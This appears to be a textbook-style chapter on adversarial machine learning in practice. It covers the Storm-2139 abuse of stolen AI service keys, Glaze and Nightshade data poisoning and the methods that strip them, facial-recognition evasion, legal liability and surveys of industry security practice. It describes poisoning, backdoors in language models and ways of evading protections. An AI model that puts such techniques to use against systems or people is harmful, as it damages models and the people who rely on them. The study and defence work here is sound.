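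Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to others; and users, who made the pictures. Users therefore needed neither a stolen key of their own nor any ability to program. Providers often offered different levels of service at different prices. The sender of an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one provider's service had more than 3,500 users, but may have wanted to make a rival look bad.

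Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images. It also covers three people, apparently living in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who used the stolen access but did not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Like many customers of the Chinese resellers, they may simply have wanted a cheap service.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, which gave the company's investigators more evidence. The investigators also used public information and tools that trace where an image came from. Members of the group supplied some of the other evidence. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, people on the channels that Microsoft was monitoring speculated about who the defendants were. One post linked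 to what seemed to be a developer's professional profile, and another said that he had revealed his name on programming sites.

Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. Others published the lawyers' personal details, in some cases with photographs. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names in case of criminal investigations. In March, Microsoft (2025) reports, the company passed evidence to American, British and European police agencies, and some users went silent.

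### Did going after people work better?

A safer image model would have blocked some of the pictures, but it would not have stopped people using a service that somebody else was paying for. Cancelling keys did not stop the group either, because it had others. The lawsuit affected everyone who depended on the seized website, and it made members afraid of exposure and suspicious of each other.

It is harder to tell how long the effect lasted. Microsoft's announcement gives no count of stolen keys or harmful images before and after the seizure, and a user who goes silent may have moved to another provider. The company also has an interest in presenting its lawsuits as a deterrent.

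Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes an earlier case, Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. When Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, total sign-ups for new accounts fell by about 60%. Microsoft had judged at least 60% of all sign-ups to be abusive, so most of the abuse seems to have stopped. The group later returned with a new website, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024.

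Lawsuits of this kind work best when many users depend on a few suppliers, because a court order against one website can then inconvenience thousands of people, although the suppliers may rebuild. Stronger protection for keys would have a longer-lasting effect, but much of it depends on Microsoft's customers, who have to change their keys regularly and keep them out of published code.

The six Chinese developers would be much harder to disrupt in this way. They have products, staff and income of their own, and American courts cannot reach most of their business. They also operate under their own names, so exposure threatens them less than it threatened an anonymous programmer. Public accusations may still have had some effect. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign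 models from organised collection for training.

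## Artists and protesters as attackers

AI companies have trained image generators on billions of pictures from the web, mostly without asking the artists. Some artists now alter their pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on them learns something false. In the standard terminology, such an artist is the attacker and the company is the victim, though many artists would reverse those roles.

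### What the artists wanted

A person can imitate an artist's style by downloading as few as 20 of the artist's pictures and fine-tuning a public image generator on them. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that this took about 18 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. Copyright gives artists limited help because it protects particular works and not a style, as the University of Cambridge notes in an article on tools for artists.

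In September 2022, artists contacted computer scientists at the University of Chicago. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the painter Karla Ortiz wanted a tool that would make an image generator produce bananas when someone typed her name. The researchers released Glaze, a free program with a similar purpose, in March 2023.

They also surveyed 1,156 artists, 97% of whom expected image generators to reduce some artists' job security. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had cut back on posting or expected to. Many objected less to AI art itself than to companies using their work without permission or payment. The sample probably overstates artists' hostility, since artists' organisations circulated the survey and one of them was raising money to fight AI art.

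### What Glaze does to a picture

An image generator represents a picture as a list of numbers, called features, that record its objects, colours and style. Glaze changes the pixels so that the picture looks almost the same to a person but its features resemble those of a picture in another style.

Suppose an artist wants to protect a realistic charcoal portrait. Glaze first picks a clearly different style, such as abstract painting, and makes a temporary copy of the portrait in that style. It then looks for a small change δ to the original portrait x that brings its features close to the copy's:

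minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(copy)) subject to size(δ) < p

Φ is the feature extractor, and p limits how visible the change may be. The copy shows the same face in the same position, so the calculation mainly alters the features that represent style. The artist posts x + δ and discards the copy. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on enough of these pictures should get abstract paintings, or a muddle of two styles, when they ask it for the artist's work.

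Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of an attacker who has to keep a change undetectable. Artists come close, because customers need to see the picture more or less as the artist made it. Even so, about a third of the surveyed artists were willing to post pictures with clearly visible changes, and more than 80% already protected their work with watermarks or low resolution.

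To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues imitated four living artists and nine historical ones, then asked other artists whether the protection had worked:

| Pictures used to imitate the artist | Raters who judged the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | about 4% |
| All protected | 93–94% |
| One quarter protected | 87% |
| Protected, then processed to remove the protection | at least 85% |

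### What Nightshade does

Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an individual artist's work. The laboratory that made Glaze released Nightshade in January 2024 to deter companies from collecting pictures for training without permission.

Nightshade uses a similar calculation but changes the apparent subject instead of the style. Given an artist's picture of a dog captioned "dog", Nightshade generates a picture of a cat and alters the dog picture until its features resemble the cat's. A model that trains on many such pictures learns to draw something like a cat when a user asks for a dog. The caption matters, and DailyAI advises artists to put the subject's name in or near the picture.

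Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that only a small share of a training set shows any one subject, so a few altered pictures can have an effect even among billions. In their tests, about 100 poisoned pictures could spoil a model's drawings of a subject, and the damage spread to related words. Similarly, a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a language model.

Nightshade's developers say their goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until companies find it worth paying for pictures. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory, compared the tool to putting hot sauce in a lunch that colleagues keep stealing from the office fridge, The Week's *Nightshade* reports. Others have likened it to a cyberattack. When MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI about such tools, the company referred to "this type of abuse", according to Wikiwand's *Draft:Glaze (software)*.

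People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and by mid-2025 the two tools together had almost nine million downloads. One person may download several versions, so these figures don't show how many artists use the tools. It is unclear whether any company has changed how it collects pictures because of Nightshade.

### Removing the protection

An artist has to post a picture before anyone tries to copy it, so the copier can study the protection and choose a method that defeats it. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found several limitations in an early method for removing the protection, but the next method was harder to dismiss.

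In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they trained one model on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected ones. Paid workers then compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, and chose the one with the better style or quality. They would choose the picture from the model trained on protected work half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

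The raters chose it about 30% of the time against Glaze, even when the researchers did not try to remove the protection. The original tests had implied a rate of at most 10%. The researchers had used a different, widely available training program, and an artist cannot control which program a copier uses. When they added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through an upscaler, a tool that sharpens and enlarges images, the median rose to about 40%. Most of these raters were not artists, unlike those in the Glaze tests. Hönig and colleagues had wanted to use artists, but most of those they asked were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in the tools.

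The Glaze team confirmed some of these results and released a more resistant version. It replied that the upscaler also destroys parts of the original, especially in faces and textured work. It also rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which people use even though attackers sometimes get past them. But an artist cannot update the protection on a picture that someone has already downloaded, whereas a company can update a spam filter for all future messages.

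In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise and remove the alterations. Anyone can make as many training examples as they need by running the protection tools on their own pictures. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. If it did as well on pictures from the web, artists would have to post about 500,000 poisoned pictures of dogs to get the 100 that Nightshade needs past it.

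The Glaze team has kept its program's code private to hinder such work, and the LightShed team shares its code only on request, for research. A copier may not need either program's code. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed six kinds of protection by giving protected pictures to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". Their tests of style protection covered Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, but not Glaze or Nightshade. On Mist, the method worked better than LightShed.

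Newer research also shows that averages are a poor guide for individual artists. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six other protection methods on 300 artworks. It counted a picture as protected if at least about half of the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. When every picture got the same setting, 18% fell below that standard, including nearly half of the quarter that were hardest to protect. The researchers also built a program that predicts how each picture will respond and chooses a setting to suit it. This reduced the failure rate to about 4% overall and about 3% in the hardest quarter, without making the changes to the pictures more visible on average.

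Even the strongest setting protected only about half of the pictures after noise and upscaling. The program could partly predict which pictures would stay protected. It gave warnings for 48% of all the pictures, and a third of those kept their protection, compared with three quarters of the rest. An artist who gets a warning can keep the picture offline.

### What is it worth to raise a copier's costs?

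The value of a weak protection depends on what the artist would have done without it. Suppose artists have a 30% chance of being imitated if they post unprotected pictures, a 20% chance if they post protected ones, and no chance if they post nothing. Protection lowers the risk by ten percentage points for an artist who would have posted anyway. But an artist who posts only because the protection exists goes from no risk to a 20% risk, perhaps believing it is close to zero.

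The survey includes both kinds of artist, which helps explain why the two teams disagree. The Glaze team is thinking of artists who must show their work to find customers, while Hönig and colleagues worry about artists who would have been more careful without such a tool. Honest information about the risk helps both groups, and the Glaze team warns on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and works poorly for styles that image generators have already learned.

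How well Glaze protects an artist also depends on the copier's persistence. Someone who wants a quick imitation of any fantasy illustrator may switch to an unprotected one when the first result looks wrong, which helps the artist who uses Glaze but not the profession as a whole. A copier who wants a particular artist's style has reason to spend another hour on it, and will need less time as image models improve.

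Nightshade has to give a much larger opponent a financial reason to pay artists. Suppose a company can check and clean a picture for a tenth of a cent, while a licence costs $1. Cleaning a billion pictures would cost $1 million, and licensing them would cost $1 billion. At these invented prices, Nightshade would not lead the company to pay artists. MediaNama (2024) reports that the tool's developers expected companies to find ways round it eventually.

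A company might also discard the pictures it recognises as poisoned. Nightshade would then work as a "do not train" label, which would satisfy many of the artists who use it. A written label is easier to apply, but companies can ignore it without any effort. Removing Nightshade takes some work, and a company that did so would find it hard to claim afterwards that it did not know the artist objected.

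### Facial recognition and the case against robustness

People whose faces a camera records usually have even less say than artists. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue that making a system harder to attack can therefore harm the people it is used on.

One argument for attacks by artists and protesters is that facial recognition lets a government or employer identify thousands of people without their cooperation, and these people may be unable to vote on the system or opt out of it. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from pictures on the web, required people to send it a picture of their government identification to opt out. For some people, an attack may be the only way left to object. But a facial recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against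 the other.

Attacks can also help people investigate a system. One kind reveals whether a particular photograph was in the training data, which could help someone sue a company that used their face. A researcher who extracts a lender's model might discover that it takes race or gender into account. If the lender blocks extraction, it protects its property but also hides any evidence that the model does this.

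Albert and colleagues then imagine an arms race. Protesters wear masks, and the police adopt a model that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters try clothing and then glasses with patterns computed to fool the model. The police respond with a more robust model, and finally identify people by their irises or the way they walk instead of their faces. Each defence is a reasonable response to the last attack, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than before.

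The later steps are speculative, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers had tested such glasses in laboratories, but protesters, like phishers, tend to use simple methods. Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and carried umbrellas in 2019, and the government responded that October by banning masks at protests. A state that can ban masks does not need a more robust model, though one would help it identify people who break the ban.

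The paper recommends that companies check how customers will use their systems and refuse to help strengthen those systems where human rights are at risk. It also suggests that systems record attacks so that outsiders can detect abuse. This could backfire, since a record of everyone who tried to defeat a camera would help the police the protesters are avoiding.

### What researchers say about attackers

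Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, examined whether researchers consider such uses. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the possible social effects of their work. The team searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "attack" and "robust", read the 154 matches and kept 91 that dealt with attacks on models. Of these, 88 included a statement on social effects. All four team members classified the 16 papers the conference had singled out for distinction, and two members classified each of the others. They settled disagreements by discussion.

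| Assumption in the statement | Accepted | Rejected | Unclear or not discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

Most of the researchers held the assumption about robustness, but only 43% of the statements treated attackers as bad and defenders as good. The abstract says that most researchers held both assumptions, but the second had a majority only among the 46 statements that took a position.

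The statements are also limited evidence of what people believe. Two thirds mainly repeated their paper's conclusions, and authors may have written them quickly to satisfy a new rule. Two of the four people who classified them, Albert and Kumar, had already argued that the field neglected useful attacks. Still, authors were specifically asked about harm, and only 13 of the 88 statements named a social harm other than a security problem. This suggests that many authors had not considered that a robust system might itself be harmful.

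### Can a threat model be neutral?

Most of the techniques in this dispute have respectable and criminal uses:

| Technique | Protective use | Criminal or harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or changing a face | A protester avoids identification | A fraudster claims someone else's benefits |
| Slightly altering a picture | An artist prevents imitation | A spammer gets a forbidden image past a filter |
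| Poisoning training data | An artist deters unlicensed use | A company sabotages a rival's model |
| Extracting a model | A researcher looks for discrimination | A competitor avoids the cost of development |

An engineer can measure how often a mask defeats a camera without knowing who is wearing it, so a threat model can be neutral in that sense. But it must include what the wearer is trying to achieve, because the same error rate can have opposite consequences.

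Suppose a disguise fools a recognition system 95% of the time, and a protester walks past 20 cameras. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one camera identifies the protester is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Now suppose an identity check stops a fraudster 95% of the time, and the fraudster tries 20 times. The chance of at least one success is also 64%. A single robustness score would not show that the protester has to succeed every time while the fraudster has to succeed only once.

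The argument against robustness is strongest when a company knows its customer, because the company can strengthen the face check that protects benefit claimants from identity theft and refuse to do so for a government that arrests peaceful protesters. The argument is weaker against publishing a general defence, since the author cannot choose who will use it. Withholding the defence would also leave the claimants exposed, and the government might develop its own. A researcher can at least state who would be harmed if the defence worked, as well as who would be harmed if it failed.

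### Which attacks are likely to bring liability

Whether an attack is legal depends on both the attacker's intent and how they carry it out. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which Kumar co-wrote, applied existing US law, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to attacks from the research literature. The Act prohibits entering a computer without authorisation, exceeding authorised access and causing damage without authorisation.

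| Act | Assessment in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Secretly replacing a model while someone downloads it | Clear violation |
| Poisoning medical data so that patients get wrong doses | Plausible violation, if the poisoned data count as harmful code |
| Teaching a public chatbot to be abusive | Unclear, because the chatbot invites people to influence it |
| Altering a cheque so that a bank's software misreads the amount | Possible violation, and probably wire fraud |
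| Putting misleading stickers on a stop sign | Arguable |
| Copying a model through its public interface | Probably no copyright infringement; possible breach of contract or trade-secret law |

Since then, US courts have narrowed part of the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. This weakens the argument, which some courts had accepted, that breaking a website's terms of use is a computer crime. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that collecting data from public web pages probably does not count as unauthorised access. That helps both researchers who investigate companies and companies that collect artists' pictures. Neither ruling removed the ban on causing damage, and testers still want the safe harbours that some researchers have proposed.

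Nightshade is hard to fit into these categories. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* found no direct precedent. An artist who posts an altered picture on their own website does not enter anyone's computer, and the company chooses to download it. To prosecute the artist for damage, a prosecutor would probably have to show that posting the picture amounted to sending harmful code and that the artist intended the harm. The developers' statement that they do not want to break models could help an artist dispute intent. Someone who uploaded thousands of poisoned pictures under false captions to a rival's training set would be in a weaker position.

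A protester in a mask does not enter a computer either, but may break a law against masks. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, restricts facial recognition instead. It bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web, and allows police to use live facial recognition in public only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person. It also requires high-risk systems to resist poisoning and adversarial examples. Legislators decided whether a system may be used separately from how well it must withstand attack, so a protester's protection depends mainly on how broadly the police can interpret the exceptions.

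Companies may also be liable when someone else attacks their product. The 2018 paper considered a drone that injures someone after an adversarial example fools its camera, and found it unclear who would pay, partly because the industry had no agreed standard of care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows courts to consider its security when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability for a defect just because an attacker exploited it.

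## What interviews with companies show about defenders

A company that may have to pay for damage from attacks on its product has a reason to prevent them, but it also needs employees who know about such attacks and have the time and authority to act. Since 2020, several research teams have asked practitioners (people who build, run or secure machine-learning systems at work) what they know about attacks on models and what they do about them.

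### Knowledge and tools in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Most of the organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's computers. Sometimes one person did both jobs.

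Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by including three government bodies that did not give a usable answer. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing emails and malware.

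The researchers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could name only one attack. Researchers had studied adversarial examples the most, but of the attacks that were chosen at all, organisations chose them least often. Kumar and colleagues suspected that the chatbot Tay had made poisoning famous, and one financial company mentioned Tay.

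Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow were already safe from attack, because the large companies that publish them would have tested them. Ten organisations rented models from a cloud provider (Microsoft is itself a cloud provider), and one respondent expected the provider to make the models robust.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed individual practitioners online between July and October 2020. The survey described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and asked who had heard of them. Of the 83 participants, 24% knew none of the four.

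About 65% of respondents said that securing their models was important or very important, but this had little relation to their awareness, with a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Awareness was more strongly correlated with years of experience in machine learning, at 0.36, while academic degrees and company size made no clear difference. 30% had learned about the security or privacy of models at university, and 73% had learned through practice.

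The survey probably overstates awareness among practitioners in general. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and the researchers then removed 11 students. The introduction said the survey was about security and privacy, and nobody was paid, so people interested in the subject were more likely to take part.

### What practitioners drew

A mental model is a person's lasting internal picture of how something works. People who think a thermostat works like a tap, for example, turn it all the way up to warm a room faster. Similarly, someone who thinks attackers must break into a computer before they can fool a machine learning model will spend money on passwords and leave the machine learning model as it is.

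In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to find out how practitioners picture attacks. Participants described a project they had worked on, drew its stages on a digital whiteboard and explained where an attacker might interfere. The researchers then described particular attacks and asked how these would apply to the project. Some participants added the attacks to their drawings in another colour.

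In both their drawings and the conversations, participants mixed attacks on the model with ordinary computer security. One started to explain how someone might evade the model and ended with "which keys we use", meaning the codes that give access to a system. Another thought an attacker would have to log in to the company's computer to learn what was in the training data, although sending queries to the model may be enough. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software package, and drew an arrow from the word to the packages his team used.

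Participants still treated the two kinds of threat differently. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned something that would hinder an attack on the model, but they had often introduced it for another reason, such as catching errors in the data. Four passed responsibility for attacks on the model to a client or another team. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability.

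Mixing the two subjects is sometimes reasonable. If a company trains a model only on its own records, an outsider who wants to poison the model probably has to break in first. Participants also tended to describe whole systems, sometimes with several models in a row, whereas research papers usually examine one model alone. Participants went wrong mainly when outsiders could already send inputs to the model and they still assumed an attacker would have to break in.

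Participants' education did not reliably indicate who understood the attacks. One participant who reported no education in security pointed out that somebody could submit 100,000 images, collect the results and build a copy of the model. With 15 participants, the study can show that misunderstandings of the attacks exist but not how common they are. It also leaves out large companies, because the two multinationals the researchers approached refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

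### What practitioners had seen

Much of the same team then collected answers from 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, first presented this work under the title *Why do so?* They asked whether participants had ever seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. Twenty-four people (17%) had, but few of their descriptions concerned an attack on a model:

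| What participants described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other attacks not aimed at the model | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five relevant reports, three of evasion and two of poisoning, are uncertain. Two of the evasion reports concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants sent spam to improve their chances with a recruitment system. One of the poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Like the intern at ByteDance, they had a grievance and could reach the data without any technical trick.

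The count may also be too low, because people don't always recognise an attack as one. While discussing an attack on private training data, one participant described users who tried out comments to see which ones triggered a spam filter, then shared what they had learned. This is evasion, much like the spam experiment with paid volunteers. Conversely, another participant had seen a fault that looked like an attack. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware had become so common in the training data that it spoiled the model, as the mutant ransomware on VirusTotal might have done.

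About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely. Fourteen dismissed poisoning because outsiders had no access to the data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to try it. Three said that copying their model would be pointless because they replaced it so often. A few answers showed confusion, such as five that dismissed evasion by talking about training data.

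People who said they knew about attacks on models were more worried by them and reported more protective measures. Education might therefore improve defences, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about the subject. To check that participants were not agreeing with everything, Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, though some still found it worrying.

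### Why defences are missing

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) was the first of these studies to set out to explain why companies left their models unprotected. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited them through the freelancing website Upwork and paid them $89. The advertisement did not mention security, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in it. Almost half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

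Mink and colleagues found three groups of obstacles. People had little reason to learn about the attacks and little usable material to learn from. They could not assess the risk to their own models. In their organisations, nobody was clearly responsible for the problem, and other goals took priority.

Participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required. Only one, who worked in defence, had received a task that explicitly included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the subject at university, but none of them could describe a concrete defence. Others had found it by chance in podcasts or on social media, which focused on attacks and rarely explained how to counter them.

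Research papers contain more detail, but the participant from the defence sector guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read them. Another participant had to read a paper three or four times. Colleagues helped participants with other difficult subjects, but usually knew no more than they did about this one. At one company, staff gave lunchtime talks so that teams could learn from each other, but a participant could not remember any about security.

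Participants constantly tested their models for accuracy. One offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke his model. This resembles red teaming, except that the colleagues were looking for strange inputs rather than ones that would benefit an attacker. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a finished model for attacks.

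Some participants watched for changes in the data or waited for customers to complain. These methods might reveal a poisoned model once it was making many mistakes, but they would probably miss a few successful evasions. Others relied on protection that did not fit the threat. One company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, yet its engineer believed that an attacker would first have to get into the company's internal systems. A participant in banking trusted the security team to stop attackers before they reached the model, although a dishonest client could misuse the model without breaking in.

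Even participants who wanted to act often had nobody to work with. Data scientists did not know how other teams had collected the data, and engineers did not know what the data would be used for. The participant in banking said that his team and the security team lived in different worlds. Only one participant knew of a team responsible for dealing with attacks on models. Others assigned the job to security programmers, web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. A few took it on themselves, including one who removed private information from a dataset without being asked.

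Defences also take time and money, and some make the model less accurate. One participant thought that proper protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because errors lose it money. Many hoped to find a ready-made defence in the libraries or cloud services they already used. Free tools existed, but no participant knew of any. The security analysts in the Microsoft study also relied on the libraries, which they assumed were already safe.

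### How a known weakness stays open

These obstacles can add up. Suppose an insurer is developing a model to approve claims for cracked phone screens from photographs. A data scientist testing it notices that it accepts a mirrored copy of a photograph from an earlier claim. She learned about accuracy at university and about passwords in the company's security course, so she records the copy as an unusual input and does not think of fraud.

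The test set contains 10,000 photographs, including ten mirrored copies. If the model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point and still meets the target. She tells the security team about the problem, and they check that outsiders can't get into the servers and find nothing wrong. The data engineers could compare each new photograph with the old ones, but they haven't heard about the problem. The product manager, who has a deadline, adds a fix to the list of improvements to make after the launch.

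Once in use, the model handles 20,000 claims a month and approves 80% of them. A few fraudsters discover the weakness and submit an extra 40 claims a month with mirrored photographs, each claim worth $200. The model approves them all, which raises the approval rate to 80.04%. The rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points by chance, so the monthly report looks normal while the insurer loses $8,000 a month. At the next planning meeting, nobody can point to an incident, and improvements that customers have asked for take priority over fixing the weakness.

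Each person in this story deals with the part of the problem that falls under their job, but nobody is responsible for the weakness itself, and nobody decides to accept the fraud. Accepting it might be sensible if the fix cost more than the losses, but someone would have to know about the losses to make that decision.

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies appoint someone to deal with attacks on models, encourage "champions" who raise the subject within their own teams, and start with simple monitoring before paying for expensive defences. At the insurer, a champion might have recognised the mirrored photograph as a way to steal, but would still have needed the data engineers' time, which the appointed person could have requested.

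The kind of monitoring matters too. If an employee checked 300 approved claims at random each month, the chance of missing all 40 false ones would be

(1 − 40/16,040)^300 ≈ 47%

A program that looks for near-identical photographs, including mirrored ones, could check every claim. But the insurer would write one only after somebody had thought about how a fraudster might use the model.

### Security staff and model builders

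Security training might help if the people who build models know little about attackers. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. They report that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security, but not with one in machine learning.

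The data only weakly support this conclusion. It is based on answers about how relevant security is to machine learning, which is not the same as worry about attacks. Three of the five people without a security education chose "extremely relevant". Of the seven people with a security education, one chose "extremely relevant" and six chose "moderately relevant".

The statistics are also doubtful. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which measures how surprising a result would be if education made no difference. They reported 0.035 for security education, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.056 for machine-learning education, which is above it. But each figure is the probability of one exact set of answers, and the test should also count every other set that is equally or less likely. Including those sets raises both figures to about 0.07, so the survey does not show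 that one kind of education matters more than the other.

In a second study, the team gave 15 students two puzzles about manipulating a model through its training data. Twelve solved the easier one, and nobody solved the harder one, which required poisoning a chatbot. Afterwards, more students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. Practical exercises may therefore correct this belief, which kept some of Mink's participants from learning about attacks, though most of the students were already interested in security.

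Security analysts and data scientists can find it difficult to work together even in the same department. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed six security analysts, six data scientists and three leaders in the cybersecurity department of a large international bank. The data scientists built AI tools to help the analysts detect attacks, but the analysts made little use of them. They distrusted the results, could not see how the models had reached them, worried about their jobs and had few effective ways to give feedback.

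The study is about using AI for defence, not about attacks on the AI. Still, analysts are often the first to notice that a detector has missed something, and a data scientist who never hears from them cannot tell whether someone is learning to evade the detector. Some of the bank's analysts spent part of their time, such as a day a week, on projects with the data scientists. Slavova and Zhauniarovich recommend more of this cooperation, along with mentoring and better channels for feedback.

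*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) extends this research to language models through interviews with 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. When the study began, it was unclear whether and how such teams used language models. A company may therefore have to decide who protects the models its security team uses, as well as those it sells.

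### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

Practitioners may neglect attacks on models because they seldom experience any. Only five of the 139 people in the questionnaire described one. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, suggests that companies give outsiders too little access to their models for many attacks to be possible. Several of Mink's participants forecast sales or government finances, where an outsider would have trouble reaching the model. Ignoring evasion is probably right in those cases, even if the practitioner has never considered it.

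But people can report only the attacks they notice. The reported rate of 3.6% (five out of 139) would be the same if 3.6% of practitioners had faced an attack and all of them had noticed, or if 36% had faced one and a tenth of them had noticed. None of Mink's participants monitored their models for attacks, so the second possibility is hard to rule out.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence that no attack happened for some kinds of attack than for others. Public abuse of a system, as with Tay, is hard to miss, and large-scale fraud eventually appears in the accounts, but someone who copies a model through ordinary queries may leave no sign that the owner would recognise.

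People who do look for attacks have found some. One of Bieringer's participants, who worked in cybersecurity and considered monitoring essential, had seen "plenty of cases" in which people deliberately got round a system. He described common criminals who exploited gaps in the AI or the procedures around it and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. The company whose analysts reviewed uncertain phishing pages also had examples to show researchers, and most were just as simple. Both worked in security, where attackers have an obvious motive, so their experience does not show that a company that forecasts sales is under attack.

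The evidence that nobody monitors for attacks on models has limits. Mink's participants could describe only what they knew, and a freelancer may never hear what a client's security team does. Kumar and colleagues also interviewed security staff, who mostly could not detect or respond to such attacks, but that was in 2020. Both samples were small and included only people and organisations willing to talk. Studies from 2023 or earlier are also weak evidence of how companies now protect chatbots and AI agents, which far more outsiders can reach.

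A company can estimate how often people attack its own model more easily than researchers can for a whole industry. It can log what people send to the model, have someone from security and one of the model's developers review the oddest inputs together each month, and count those that seem deliberate. Without at least a rough count, the company cannot tell whether a more robust but less accurate model would be worth having.

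## When a stronger model is worth its cost

Before counting attacks, a company can rule out those that nobody could carry out. For example, outsiders can't try inputs on a model that only five employees can use. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* asked 271 practitioners in 2023 what outsiders could access in one of their projects, then compared the answers with what six well-studied attacks require.

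### Which attacks outsiders could carry out

| Attack | Projects that met its conditions |
|---|---|
| Poisoning through direct access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Planting a backdoor and later triggering it | 4.7% |
| Evasion by someone who has the model | 4.1% |
| Evasion by someone who can only send inputs | 34.6% |
| Copying the model | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 37.3% |
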